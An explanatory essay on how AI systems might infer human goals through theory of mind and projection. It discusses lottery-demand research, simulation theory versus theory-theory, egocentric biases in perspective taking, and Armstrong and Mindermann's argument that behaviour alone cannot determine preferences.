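# Theory of mind and projection as a way for AI to infer human goals

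## What it takes to tell what a person wants

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and to oneself. People use it constantly, mostly without noticing. One way they seem to do it is through projection, in which they start from their own preferences and beliefs, imagine the other person's situation, and infer what they would want there. This ability interests researchers who hope to build AI systems that act on human goals, because if a machine could work out what people want roughly as a friend does, nobody would have to list those goals by hand. Whether a machine could do so is an open question, and the difficulty appears even in ordinary cases.

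### A lottery ticket

A woman tells her friends that she is trying to save money. Every Friday she buys a two-dollar lottery ticket.

Perhaps she enjoys the game, and the two dollars pay for entertainment, like a cinema ticket. Or perhaps she likes daydreaming before the draw. In either case, a preference explains the purchase. But she may also think her chance of winning is far better than it is. Then a false belief explains the purchase, and she may want to save as much as she says. Or she may know the odds and prefer to have the money at the end of the year, but give in each Friday because the pleasure comes now and the cost comes later. That would be a bias, a systematic departure of a person's choices from what would best serve their preferences, given their beliefs. She may also not mean what she says about saving.

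A friend who wanted to help would act differently in each case. The woman who enjoys the game needs no help, the one who misjudges the odds needs someone to show her the arithmetic, and the one who gives in might be grateful if someone else held her wallet on Fridays.

In *What Drives Demand for State-Run Lotteries?*, the economists Lockwood, Allcott and colleagues (2025) studied this puzzle by combining sales records with a national survey to estimate how much of American lottery spending comes from mistakes. In the working-paper version, they assume a person buys a ticket when it feels worth more than its price. They define bias as the gap between what the ticket feels worth at the moment of choice and what it is worth by the standard that ought to count for the buyer's welfare. Several interpretations of the Friday ticket can then be written as short formulas. Suppose the prizes, weighted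 by their true odds, make a two-dollar ticket worth 60 cents, which is about right for the big multi-state jackpot games. The other figures below are invented to fit the formulas.

| Reading | What inflates the ticket | Feels worth | Is worth to her |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Enjoys the anticipation | $1.80 of real pleasure on top of the 60 cents | $2.40 | $2.40 |
| Misjudges the odds | Thinks her chance is four times what it is | $2.40 | $0.60 |
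| Overweights the present | 90 cents of real pleasure, while she counts everything later at half its value | $2.40 | $1.50 |
| Misforecasts happiness | Thinks the prize would do her four times as much good as it would | $2.40 | $0.60 |

All four women hand over their two dollars, and only the one who enjoys the anticipation gets her money's worth. (The economists file misjudged odds under bias. In the vocabulary used here they are a false belief, because bias takes the person's beliefs as given. Misforecast happiness sits awkwardly between the two, and arguably it is a false belief about oneself.)

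Lockwood and colleagues found that lottery ticket sales rise over three times as much when the expected value of the jackpot goes up by a dollar as when the ticket price falls by a dollar. Buyers therefore give the jackpot much more weight than its odds justify, but sales records could not show whether they do so out of pleasure or error. So the economists also used answers from 2,879 people. Some questions were meant to measure preferences, such as whether playing "seems fun" and whether the person enjoys thinking about life after a win. Others were meant to measure bias, including tests of statistical reasoning and a question about playing too much or too little.

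Lockwood and colleagues predict from the answers that Americans would spend 43 percent less on lotteries if they were unbiased. They attribute the remaining spending to other factors, such as anticipation and entertainment. They caution in the working paper that these statistical associations may not be causal. Correcting one mistaken belief might instead increase ticket sales, because people guessed on average that lotteries pay out 29 percent of their takings in prizes, when the true figure is 60 percent.

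The 43 percent also depends on how Lockwood and colleagues defined an unbiased person, which sales records cannot settle. Their unbiased person has, for example, the best scores in the sample on the tests of financial literacy and statistical reasoning, and reports playing the lottery "the right amount". These benchmarks are sensible, but they are judgements about what counts as an error. Such a judgement is a normative assumption, which is an assumption about an agent's preferences or biases that nobody can deduce from observation alone.

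### Policy, reward function, planner

That term comes from work on AI, where the same problem has a more abstract form. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use three mathematical objects to describe a person. The policy, π, specifies what she does in every situation, such as on an ordinary Friday, when the jackpot breaks a record, or in the week after she loses her job. The reward function, R, represents what she wants by giving each action in each situation a value between −1 and 1. The planner, p, is the rule that turns the reward function into the policy, so p(R) = π. It "encodes all the rationality, irrationality, and biases of the human".

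An observer sees parts of a person's policy π and wants to infer the reward function R, but the planner p that turns R into π is also hidden. If a person buys a lottery ticket every Friday, the reward function might value the ticket and the planner might be sensible, or the reward function might value only savings and the planner might not account for anything past the weekend. This scheme has no separate place for beliefs, so a false belief about the odds has to be part of the planner too. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that even perfect knowledge of the policy does not determine which pair of planner and reward function is correct.

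Engineers who infer goals from behaviour, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning, usually get around this problem by assuming a planner. A common choice is "noisy rationality", which assumes that the person mostly picks good options and sometimes slips, and that the probability of an action grows with the exponential of its value to her. This works tolerably when mistakes are random. But fifty-two Fridays in a row do not look like random slips, so a program built on this assumption would tend to infer that the woman wants the tickets. That might be right, but the program would infer the same thing if she gave in every week and regretted it.

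### Putting oneself in the other's place

Her friends would probably have an opinion about her by the second or third ticket, even though they do not reason with exponentials. They would be using theory of mind, a term that comes from research on apes. In *Does the chimpanzee have a theory of mind?*, Premack and Woodruff (1978) said that an animal or a person has a theory of mind when it attributes mental states to itself and to other creatures. They called it a theory because nobody can observe such states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can predict behaviour.

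Projection was a rival explanation to theory of mind from the start. Premack and Woodruff showed a chimpanzee called Sarah short films of a man struggling with a problem, such as bananas out of his reach, and let her choose between two photographs, one of which showed the solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. She might have attributed a purpose and some knowledge to the man, or she might have put herself in his place and picked what she would do, which Premack and Woodruff called "empathy".

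They saw that changing the actor would help tell the two apart, since an animal that only asks what it would do itself should choose the same way whoever is in the film. Sarah chose the photograph with the good outcome in all eight trials when the actor was Keith, her favourite trainer, but in only two of eight when it was Bill, for whom she had shown no affection. In the other six, she picked pictures in which he failed or came to harm. Only one animal was tested, and she may have been choosing what she would like to see happen to Bill rather than what she expected him to do. So the result counts against pure projection but leaves open how much Sarah understood of what either man knew or believed.

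In a footnote, Premack and Woodruff distinguish asking "What would I do in his position?" from asking "What would I do in that position if I were three years old?" Answering the second question takes some knowledge of what three-year-olds know. The distinction also matters when projecting onto other people. Suppose a woman buys a lottery ticket every week. Someone who has never gambled may find that he would only do this if he were confused about the odds, and conclude that she is confused, while someone who likes a small bet will conclude that she is having fun. Either of them can correct his first answer, but only with information about how she differs from him, which projection can't provide.

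In ordinary use, "empathy" covers several things that can occur separately. Suppose the woman checks her numbers and has lost again. A friend may know that she is disappointed. He may also feel some of the disappointment on her behalf. And he may care, meaning that he wants things to go better for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* lists this caring separately, as sympathy. The entry also distinguishes empathy from contagion, where a person catches a mood without noticing whose it was, and from personal distress, where someone else's trouble makes one feel bad for oneself.

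Sharing a feeling does not always lead to caring, since someone overwhelmed by another person's misery can become unable to attend to that person. Caring does not require sharing the feeling either, because a detached recognition that someone is in need may be enough. Inferring a person's goals requires only understanding them, not sharing their feelings or caring about them. A good confidence trickster understands people well, and an AI could likewise read people perfectly without wishing them well.

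### The interpreter

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) models a person as a diagram of beliefs, preferences and biases that together explain the person's actions. It adds a component that interprets other humans, the "Human Agency Interpreter", which Armstrong describes as "basically the theory of mind". Green arrows in the diagram show that people do much of this interpreting by projecting their own preferences and beliefs onto the other person. Armstrong calls this projection empathy, without implying warmth.

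Here, "interpreter" means whatever in a human mind turns observed behaviour into a judgement about goals, beliefs and biases. Armstrong offers the diagram as a supposition and cites no experiments for it, so it is best read as a way of posing the problem. The idea is still appealing because people do distinguish one another's preferences from their mistakes, at least approximately, so they must be relying on normative assumptions of some kind. A machine that had the interpreter would also have those assumptions, and could apply them to the woman with the ticket. Armstrong is unsure whether anyone can extract the interpreter, since it may be entangled with everything else in the brain.

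### What "formalise" can mean

A machine would need the interpreter in a form it can run. People who talk about formalising theory of mind can mean quite different things by it.

The most literal way to give an AI a theory of mind is to write the procedure down as explicit rules or equations that a programmer could type in. In an earlier post, *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, Armstrong argues that an AI needs a human theory of mind to infer what people want from what they do. He adds that humans have this ability instinctively and cannot easily spell it out. He cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find effortless are often the hardest to program, and concludes that putting theory of mind into an AI will be very hard and take deliberate work.

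Another approach is to try to locate the interpreter in the brain. The 2022 review *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science, Neuroscience, and AI* lists regions involved in theory-of-mind tasks in the frontal, temporal and parietal lobes, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the temporo-parietal junction, but a list of regions is far from a procedure for telling what a person wants. In a comment on Armstrong's August post, Steven Byrnes asked whether even a perfect model of the brain would help. He guessed that it would not without a further function that takes the model and outputs the person's beliefs, preferences and biases.

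Armstrong replied six days later with a companion post, also titled *Learning human preferences*, that distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge is knowing what the agent does in every circumstance, white-box knowledge is knowing the mechanism that produces the behaviour, and structured white-box knowledge is also knowing what the parts of the mechanism mean. Knowing the mechanism isn't enough to establish what its parts mean, because someone with only a wiring diagram could swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences" between two modules and the diagram would fit just as well. A brain scan provides at most partial white-box knowledge, without labels for the parts.

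The remaining possibility is for a machine to learn the procedure from examples, without anyone writing it down or locating it. A commenter on the *Ultra-simplified research agenda* made the case by applying Armstrong's argument to recognising cats in pictures. People also do this instinctively and cannot explain how, yet general learning methods do it well and tend to beat solutions hand-coded for cats. A reply said that such methods might work for theory of mind "if trained on that data", but would not solve the separate problem that human preferences are underdefined.

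Success in one of these senses doesn't guarantee success in the others. A trained network might sort lottery players much as their friends would without showing anyone how the friends do it. That could be good enough for inferring goals.

### Four views

Writers on the subject take roughly four positions on which of these routes could work and how much an AI would have to be given in advance.

- Behaviour alone cannot reveal goals, however much of it an AI observes, so people have to supply normative assumptions from outside.
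- Theory of mind is planning run in reverse: an observer asks which goals and beliefs would have made the observed actions likely, and a programmer can write that down as a calculation.
- Projection can itself be an algorithm, in which a machine uses its own decision-making as a first model of somebody else's and then adjusts for the differences.
- Labelled examples, meaning cases that a person has marked as a preference, a belief or a bias, are enough when a learning system also has the great mass of human writing to draw on.

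## How people use themselves as a model of others

Each of these views assumes an answer to how people understand one another, a question philosophers and psychologists have debated since the 1980s. Some argue that people use their own minds as a model of the other person's, while others argue that they apply a body of knowledge about how minds work. Experiments suggest that people do both, usually starting from their own perspective and adjusting too little for the other person's.

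### Running someone else's decision

The philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal introduced the modern form of simulation theory in separate articles in 1986, and Alvin Goldman took it up three years later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) illustrates it with a game of chess. A player who wants to know what her opponent will do pretends to have the opponent's beliefs and goals. She feeds these pretend states into her usual decision-making process and attributes the resulting decision to the opponent. The process runs "off-line", meaning she does not act on the decision.

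A friend of the woman with the lottery ticket could do the same. He pretends to want more savings and to believe that the ticket has a good chance of winning, and finds that he would buy it. But simulation goes from wants and beliefs to a choice, while he already knows her choice and is trying to work out what she wants. So he has to try several combinations of wants and beliefs and see which ones lead him to buy the ticket. More than one will, and he can't tell from the simulation which combination is hers.

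Simulation theory is appealing because it assumes little. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, who criticise the theory, compare the options to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in a storm. An engineer can work it out from aerodynamics, or she can build a model plane and watch what happens. Simulation theorists think people predict one another by the second method, using their own minds as a ready-made model. People can do this without knowing how minds reach decisions, just as someone can test a model plane without knowing aerodynamics.

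Simulation theorists disagree about how a person gets from a pretend state to a judgement about someone else. Goldman proposes three stages: a person simulates a mental state, looks inward to recognise what kind of state it is, and judges that the other person is in it. Gordon thinks looking inward is unnecessary. To find out whether Tom believes that a dog called Fido enjoys television, a person imagines being Tom and asks whether Fido enjoys television, which is a question about the dog rather than about anyone's mind. The philosopher Peter Carruthers objects that this may work for beliefs but is very hard to extend to goals, decisions or intentions. If he is right, Gordon's method is of limited use for inferring what people want. It isn't clear what question about the world someone imagining being the woman could ask to learn whether she wants the ticket or just gives in to it.

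### Applying a theory of minds

Theory-theory, the rival account, holds that people have tacit knowledge of principles that connect what others see, believe, want and do. According to one such principle, if a person wants something and believes that a certain action will get it, then, other things being equal, she will decide on that action. Someone who knows that his neighbour wants a newspaper, and that she thinks the corner shop sells it, can conclude that she will go to the shop without imagining wanting a newspaper himself. The psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman think that children build up this knowledge as scientists do, by forming hypotheses and revising them. Others, including Carruthers, think that much of it is innate. (The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* objects that the phrase "theory of mind" already takes sides in this dispute.)

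Theory-theory is the more inviting account for a programmer, since principles can be written into a program. But people cannot recite these principles, and the ones that philosophers write down apply only "other things being equal". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jimmy, a boy who is happy every time he finds a dollar. Anyone can think of occasions when finding a dollar would not please him, yet nobody seems to have memorized a list of them. Perhaps people spot these exceptions by imagining themselves in Jimmy's place. If so, they are simulating even when they appear to be following a rule.

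Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that simulating another person depends on having a theory of how people work. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on what he knows about physics. He saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be any different. Heal and Goldman replied that a person is similar to other people, but not to a bridge, so he can run the same kind of process in himself without a theory of it. This seems right, but it means that simulation is accurate only to the extent that the two people are alike. The reply also offers little help to anyone designing an AI, because a program may be too unlike a person to simulate one without a theory.

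Many researchers now favour a hybrid of theory and simulation. Nichols and Stich give theory the main role and simulation a supporting one, while Heal and Goldman do the reverse. Heal uses simulation to predict the results of a person's reasoning, and theory to predict effects that don't come from reasoning. For example, one can predict that someone who wants sushi will phone the sushi restaurant just by imagining wanting sushi, but predicting what a drug will do to her requires knowledge of the drug.

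It is unclear which side of Heal's line a bias falls on. The woman who gives in every Friday has something like a reason, because the pleasure is real. But she values her savings half as much merely because they lie in the future, which looks more like the effect of a drug than a step in an argument. If so, her friends need at least a little theory to see her as biased.

### What each account predicts about mistakes

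The accounts are hard to tell apart when people judge correctly, so much of the evidence concerns errors. Someone simulating another person has to keep their own beliefs and desires out of the simulation, which takes effort. Simulation theorists therefore predict egocentric errors, in which people attribute to others the mental state they would be in themselves. They think people by default make no adjustment for differences between themselves and the other person. For example, a man who finds candidate A obviously better will at first expect an acquaintance to vote for A. He might then recall things she has said, or what she does for entertainment, and try to imagine voting as a different sort of person.

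Theory-theory alone gives no reason to expect people's mistakes about others to be egocentric. If people apply principles, they should go wrong where a principle is false or missing. Two people with the same principles should then make the same mistake about a third person, even if they would want different things themselves. But a theory-theorist can add the principle that other people are mostly like oneself, which would also lead to egocentric errors. Such errors are therefore evidence for simulation, but not conclusive evidence.

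Theory-theorists and simulation theorists can explain young children's errors differently. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the false-belief task in 1983. In a classic version, a doll called Sally puts her ball in a basket and leaves. Another doll moves the ball to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. Four-year-olds correctly choose the basket, but three-year-olds do not. A theory-theorist can say that the younger children have not yet worked out that beliefs may be false, while a simulation theorist can say that they cannot set aside their own knowledge of where the ball is. Findings from infants complicate both explanations. Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon found in 2005 that 15-month-olds looked longer, as though surprised, when an actor did not search where she had last seen a toy.

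### Mistakes that lean towards oneself

Adults make egocentric errors about other people's choices and tastes as well as about the location of balls. In one of the four studies in *The "False Consensus Effect"* (Ross, Greene and House, 1977), 320 Stanford undergraduates each read one of four short stories that ended in a choice. In one story, a man outside a supermarket reveals that a crew has just filmed the reader praising the shop, and asks the reader to sign a release so that the film can be used in a television commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would sign, then gave their own choice. Those who would sign estimated 76 percent on average, and those who would refuse estimated 57 percent. In fact, 66 percent of the students said they would sign. Both groups erred towards their own choice, though the refusers still recognised that most people would sign. The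 gap between the two groups' estimates appeared in all four stories and averaged 17 percentage points.

To test whether this also happens when people face a real choice, Ross and colleagues asked 80 other students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The 48 who agreed estimated that 62 percent of people would agree, while those who refused estimated 33 percent.

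Another of the studies asked 80 students about 34 of their own characteristics, from shyness to eye colour. For 32 of the 34, students who had a characteristic gave higher estimates of how common it was than students who didn't, though often only slightly. Students who preferred brown bread thought that 53 percent of college students did too, while those who preferred white bread thought that 37 percent preferred brown. Estimates did not differ significantly for everyday activities, such as playing tennis or watching television.

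Ross and colleagues also asked the students to judge character, which bears more directly on inferring goals. Students who had refused to wear the sandwich board drew stronger conclusions about the personality of someone who had worn it than about someone who had refused. Students who had agreed to wear it showed no such difference. This suggests that a person who never gambles would tend to infer more about someone's character from a weekly lottery ticket than a person who gambles would.

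According to Simply Psychology's *False Consensus Effect*, this bias held up consistently in 115 tests, and people still show it when they have correct information about other people. But it is weak evidence that people predict others by simulating them. Most people spend their time with others who resemble them, so a theory built from acquaintances would produce the same bias. A person's own choice is also evidence about what people choose, and using it can be statistically sound.

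A sharper test is to change the judge's own state temporarily and see whether his judgement of other people changes too. In 2003, Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym, either before or after exercising, to imagine hikers lost in the woods without food or water, and to say whether hunger or thirst would trouble the hikers more. People who had just exercised were more likely to say thirst, both for the hikers and for themselves if they were lost. Exercise presumably doesn't change a person's theory of thirst, so this result is better evidence for simulation than the sandwich board study. It isn't conclusive, because exercise may bring thirst to mind and lead people to give it more weight when they reason about the hikers.

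In later work, Van Boven and colleagues divide such judgements into two parts. People estimate how they themselves would react in the other person's situation, then adjust this estimate for differences between themselves and that person. A man who has just got off the treadmill can therefore misjudge the hikers' reactions because he misjudges how he would react in their situation.

One egocentric error is hard for simulation theory to explain. People tend to value something more because they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. *Egocentric empathy gaps in social interaction and exchange* (Dunning, Van Boven and Loewenstein, 2001) shows that people who don't own the item fail to appreciate this, and so make poor choices when they deal with owners. Yet ownership would presumably affect a buyer's own mind in the same way, so if he imagined owning the item, he should arrive at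 something like the seller's price, but he does not. Either imagining ownership is too weak to trigger the effect, or he is applying a theory of prices that leaves ownership out.

### How strong the pull of one's own knowledge is

The best-measured egocentric error concerns knowledge. In *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, Birch and Bloom (2007) gave adults a more sensitive version of the task with Sally's ball. In their story, a girl named Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container, then rearranges all the containers so that a red one is where the blue one was. Participants gave the probability that Vicki would look first in each of the four containers. *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?* (Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt, 2014) later reused the story.

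People who knew that the violin was in the red container put the chance that Vicki would look there at 34 percent on average, compared with 23 percent for people who knew only that Denise had moved it. Each group had about fifty people. Knowing that the violin was in a purple container, which stood in a different spot, did not significantly raise the rating for purple. Birch and Bloom concluded that knowledge misleads adults when they can find some excuse for projecting it. Here the excuse was that Vicki might go back to the violin's old place, where the red container now stood.

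Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt ran versions of this experiment seven times, with over 3,000 people. They found no effect in the first. In the other six, the effect was in the expected direction but mostly much smaller than in the original. They put the overall effect at 0.20 standard deviations, or roughly five points on the hundred-point scale, compared with 0.47 standard deviations in Birch and Bloom's data. The curse of knowledge therefore probably exists in adults, but it is slight in this task. They also doubt that the measure captures only egocentrism, because in two of the seven experiments, people who knew that the violin was in the purple container also gave the red one higher ratings than people who did not know where it was.

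Children seem more prone to this bias. *Children Are Cursed* describes an experiment in which 3- to 5-year-olds judged what another person knew, and the younger children were more biased by their own knowledge than the older ones. Children who knew more than the other person overestimated what that person knew, but children who knew less did not underestimate it. If children simply used their own minds as the model, they should make both errors, because a child who doesn't know what is in a box would assume that nobody else knows either. The result looks more like difficulty ignoring a known fact than like projection in general.

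Research on hindsight bias gives another reason to doubt that all these errors come from one weakness. *Hindsight Bias and False-Belief Reasoning From Preschool to Old Age* (2021) compared false-belief errors with hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easy to foresee once one knows it. Both errors appeared consistently from early childhood to old age, but people prone to one were no more likely to be prone to the other. We would expect such a link if both errors came from a general inability to set aside what one knows.

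### Starting from oneself and adjusting

The students who would not sign the supermarket's release still guessed that most people would, so they can't have relied on projection alone. *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment* (Epley, Keysar and colleagues, 2004) proposes that people begin with their own view and move away from it in small jumps. After each jump, they check whether the result could plausibly be the other person's view, and they stop as soon as it could. If this is right, anything that cuts the process short should leave people's guesses closer to their own views.

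One of their experiments used time pressure. Ninety-six students read about events in the life of a man called Tom and heard messages he had left on an answering machine. In one message, he recommended a comedian, calling him hilarious. Some students had read that Tom loved the show and others that he found it tedious, so the same words sounded sincere to some and sarcastic to others. The students had to say whether the friend who received the message, who knew nothing about Tom's evening, would hear sarcasm.

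When the students could take their time, what they had read made little difference. They expected the friend to hear sarcasm in 50 percent of the messages that followed a bad experience and 45 percent of those that followed a good one. When they had three seconds to answer, the figures were 66 and 28 percent. The hurried students also took longer to answer when they thought the friend would hear a message differently from themselves (about 1.0 seconds) than when they thought he would hear it the same way (about 0.8 seconds).

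A reward for accuracy reduced how much people projected their own knowledge onto others. Epley and colleagues gave 61 students Coke and Pepsi to taste, told them which was which, and asked what percentage of people could tell the drinks apart without being told. The students guessed 65 percent on average, but 54 percent when the most accurate guess would win a $50 gift certificate. In a separate test, people who weren't told got it right half the time, no better than chance.

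In another experiment, 53 students heard part of a Queen song played backwards. Some knew in advance about a phrase that listeners claim to hear in it, and nearly all of those students heard the phrase. The students then estimated how many uninformed people would hear it. Among the informed students, those who nodded while answering estimated 55 percent, and those who shook their heads estimated 44 percent. Epley and colleagues had predicted this difference, reasoning that nodding makes people more willing to accept an answer. Uninformed students showed the reverse pattern, also as predicted. This is the weakest of the researchers' results, and neither difference was statistically significant by itself.

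In their last experiment, they looked at where people stop. Seventy-eight students read e-mails from Tom, again with background that made each one seem sincere or sarcastic. Some estimated what percentage of uninformed readers would take an e-mail as sincere. Others gave only the lowest and highest percentages they found plausible.

| What the students knew | Plausible range | Estimate without time pressure | Estimate under time pressure |
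| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The e-mail was sarcastic | 59 to 73 percent | 61 percent | 44 percent |
| The e-mail was sincere | 64 to 78 percent | 78 percent | 83 percent |

Without time pressure, the students' estimates were almost exactly at the end of the plausible range nearest to their own view. If people simply gave their own view too much weight, as a rival explanation holds, the estimates should fall near the middle of the range. Under time pressure, people stopped adjusting even sooner, at answers that others under the same pressure did not consider plausible. The ranges were also shifted about five points towards what the students knew, so even an estimate in the middle would be slightly egocentric.

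All five experiments concern what other people perceive or understand. Epley and colleagues expect their account to apply widely, but it is an extrapolation to say that people also start from their own wants and adjust in small jumps when judging what others want.

### Going beyond projection

Adjusting a self-based guess to fit another person takes knowledge that projection can't provide. Epley and colleagues conclude that adults combine simulation with theory. Adults start with themselves and then adjust, probably guided by theories about how people differ.

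People seem to make some allowance for other people's tastes from a very early age. In a 1997 experiment by Betty Repacholi and Alison Gopnik, toddlers tried crackers and raw broccoli, and most preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both foods and, with some of the children, acted disgusted by the crackers and delighted by the broccoli. When she held out her hand and asked for some, 14-month-olds tended to give her crackers anyway, while 18-month-olds tended to give her broccoli. A child who could only project their own tastes would have offered the crackers. Later attempts to reproduce the finding have had mixed success, so the age of 18 months is less certain than the study's fame might suggest. A toddler could also choose the broccoli by linking it to the experimenter's smile, without understanding that she wants it.

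Adults sometimes seem not to start from themselves. The psychologist Daniel Ames found in 2004 that people project more onto those they see as similar to themselves and rely more on stereotypes for those they see as different. Epley and colleagues accept this as a limit on their account. A logger who wonders what an environmentalist thinks will probably begin with his picture of environmentalists rather than with what loggers think. Epley and colleagues add that their account may apply less often to family and close friends, whose views people may already know.

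When people start from a stereotype, they can overestimate how much others differ from them. Epley and colleagues note that partisans in a dispute tend to do this with their opponents. Anyone who copies human judgements and corrects them by moving each one further from the judge's own view would therefore improve the judgements about people the judge sees as similar, but worsen those about the judge's opponents.

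### A procedure in four steps

These findings suggest a procedure that a formal account of human theory of mind would have to reproduce. No single experiment tested the whole procedure, and people may not always follow its steps in this order.

1. **Judge similarity.** Decide whether the other person is enough like oneself for one's own reactions to be a guide. If she is not, start from a stereotype or from what one already knows about her, and go to step 3.
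2. **Simulate.** Imagine being in her situation, and note what one would believe, want or do there.
3. **Adjust for known differences.** Move away from the starting point in small jumps, using what one knows about how she differs.
4. **Stop.** Accept the first answer that seems plausible. Haste brings this point closer, and a reward for accuracy moves it further away.

The steps of this procedure leave out most of what a programmer would need to specify. For step 1, the programmer would have to say in which respects the person should be similar. The woman with the lottery ticket may be the same age as her friend and do the same job, yet feel differently about money. Step 2 draws on everything the friend uses to make his own decisions. Step 3 requires the kind of knowledge that theory-theorists describe, and step 4 requires a standard of plausibility that nobody has written down.

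The experiments also did not test the judgement that matters most for inferring goals, which is whether a choice reflects a preference or a mistake. Participants judged only what other people would perceive, choose or feel. The friend who has never gambled might use the same procedure to conclude that she is confused about the odds. He imagines himself at the counter on a Friday and finds that he would keep his two dollars. He then supposes that he had misjudged the odds, and now he would buy the ticket. That explanation is plausible, so he stops there. If he had kept adjusting, he might have considered that she knows the odds and likes the game.

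## The case that behaviour alone cannot reveal goals

The friend who has never gambled stopped at the first explanation that fitted the woman's Friday tickets, but he could have gone on finding others forever. Armstrong and Mindermann give a simple proof that any goal fits any behaviour if the observer can choose the person's biases to match. They also argue that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, which is more surprising, because a preference for simplicity resolves the same difficulty in many other kinds of inference.

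### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as moving through a series of states and choosing an action in each one, with fixed probabilities determining which state comes next. They call a planner p and a reward function R compatible with the person's policy π when p(R) = π, which makes the pair (p, R) a possible account of her behaviour.

They assume that the observer knows π completely, which means knowing what the woman would do in every situation. No friend or machine could know this much, but the assumption makes the result stronger. Such an observer can't learn anything more by watching her, so observation cannot remove any remaining doubt about what she wants.

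Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it is given. The second half of the theorem is that if a planner p can produce π, then p(R) = π for some reward function R, which is true by the definition of "can produce".

A planner that ignores its reward function looks like a cheat, and Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof trivial. But nothing in the person's behaviour rules this planner out. To exclude it, an observer needs some view about how people turn wants into actions, and he can't get that view from the actions. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of David Hume's point that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is, unless one adds a further assumption. In terms of probability, working out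 how likely a policy is given a reward function means adding up over all the planners:

P(π | R) = Σₚ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum has no value until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner before seeing any behaviour.

Researchers on inverse reinforcement learning already knew of two milder problems. First, doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, leaves the best policy unchanged, but this is harmless because the person's order of preference stays the same. Second, several quite different reward functions may make the same behaviour ideal in one environment. Watching an ideally rational person in enough other environments distinguishes these functions, but more environments do not necessarily help when the person may be irrational.

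Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate the difficulty with a hand of poker. Alice has to call or fold against Bob. She has a full house, and Bob can only beat it if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing as though his cards were very strong. Alice calls. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win a large pot and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the tens. For this hand, the two reward functions are exact opposites.

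An observer could learn more by watching what Alice does when she knows Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann reply that interpreting her behaviour this way already requires a great many assumptions about people. Asking Alice may not reveal her goals either, because, as Armstrong notes in *Poker example*, people have strong motives to lie about whom they are attracted to and how they play poker. Inspecting the procedure by which she decides might reveal her goals, but only to someone who knew what its parts meant.

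### Four accounts of an umbrella

Suppose there are only two states, rain and dry, and two actions, taking an umbrella and leaving it at home. A man takes his umbrella when it rains and leaves it when it is dry, so π(rain) = take and π(dry) = leave.

The sensible account is that he likes to stay dry and finds the umbrella a slight nuisance. Say that staying dry is worth 1 to him, getting wet is worth 0, and carrying the umbrella costs 0.2. His planner picks the action with the highest reward. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to construct three other pairs for any policy whatever, which they call degenerate:

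- The indifferent planner, p_π, returns π whatever the reward function is. They pair it with a reward of zero for everything. On this account, the man wants nothing and takes his umbrella in the rain anyway.
- The greedy planner, p_g, picks the action with the highest immediate reward. They pair it with R_π, which gives 1 to whatever the man does and 0 to whatever he doesn't do. On this account, he wants to do exactly what he does.
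- The anti-greedy planner, −p_g, picks the action with the lowest immediate reward. They pair it with −R_π, which gives −1 to whatever he does. On this account, he hates everything he does and always chooses the worst option.

| State and action | Sensible reward | Zero reward | R_π | −R_π |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain, take umbrella | 0.8 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Rain, leave umbrella | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
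| Dry, take umbrella | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dry, leave umbrella | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

Each column produces the same behaviour when paired with its own planner. In the rain, for example, the anti-greedy planner compares −1 for taking the umbrella with 0 for leaving it, and picks −1. But a machine that set out to give the man what he wants would act differently depending on which column it used. With the zero reward, it would have no reason to do anything. With R_π, there would be nothing for it to improve. With −R_π, it would take his umbrella away on wet days and make him carry it on dry ones.

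Now suppose the man is forgetful and leaves his umbrella at home even when it rains. The sensible account is that he still wants to stay dry but his planner is faulty. R_π changes with his behaviour, though, so it now gives 1 to walking out into the rain without an umbrella. None of the degenerate pairs can describe someone who gets some things right and others wrong. He makes no mistakes if he wants nothing or wants whatever he does, and everything he does is a mistake if he hates whatever he does. The woman's friends need a description that allows for both when they wonder whether her lottery ticket is a lapse.

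### Why the simplest explanation is no better

These accounts are so contrived that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, might seem to rule them out. People apply the same principle when they draw a smooth curve through a set of points on a graph, even though infinitely many other curves also fit.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object. Their argument compares each pair of a planner p and a reward function R with the policy π. A very short extra program can produce π from any compatible pair by applying p to R, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than π. Other short programs can build the degenerate pairs from π, for example by giving a reward of 1 if the action matches π and 0 otherwise, so no degenerate pair is much more complex than π. The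 degenerate pairs are therefore among the simplest compatible pairs.

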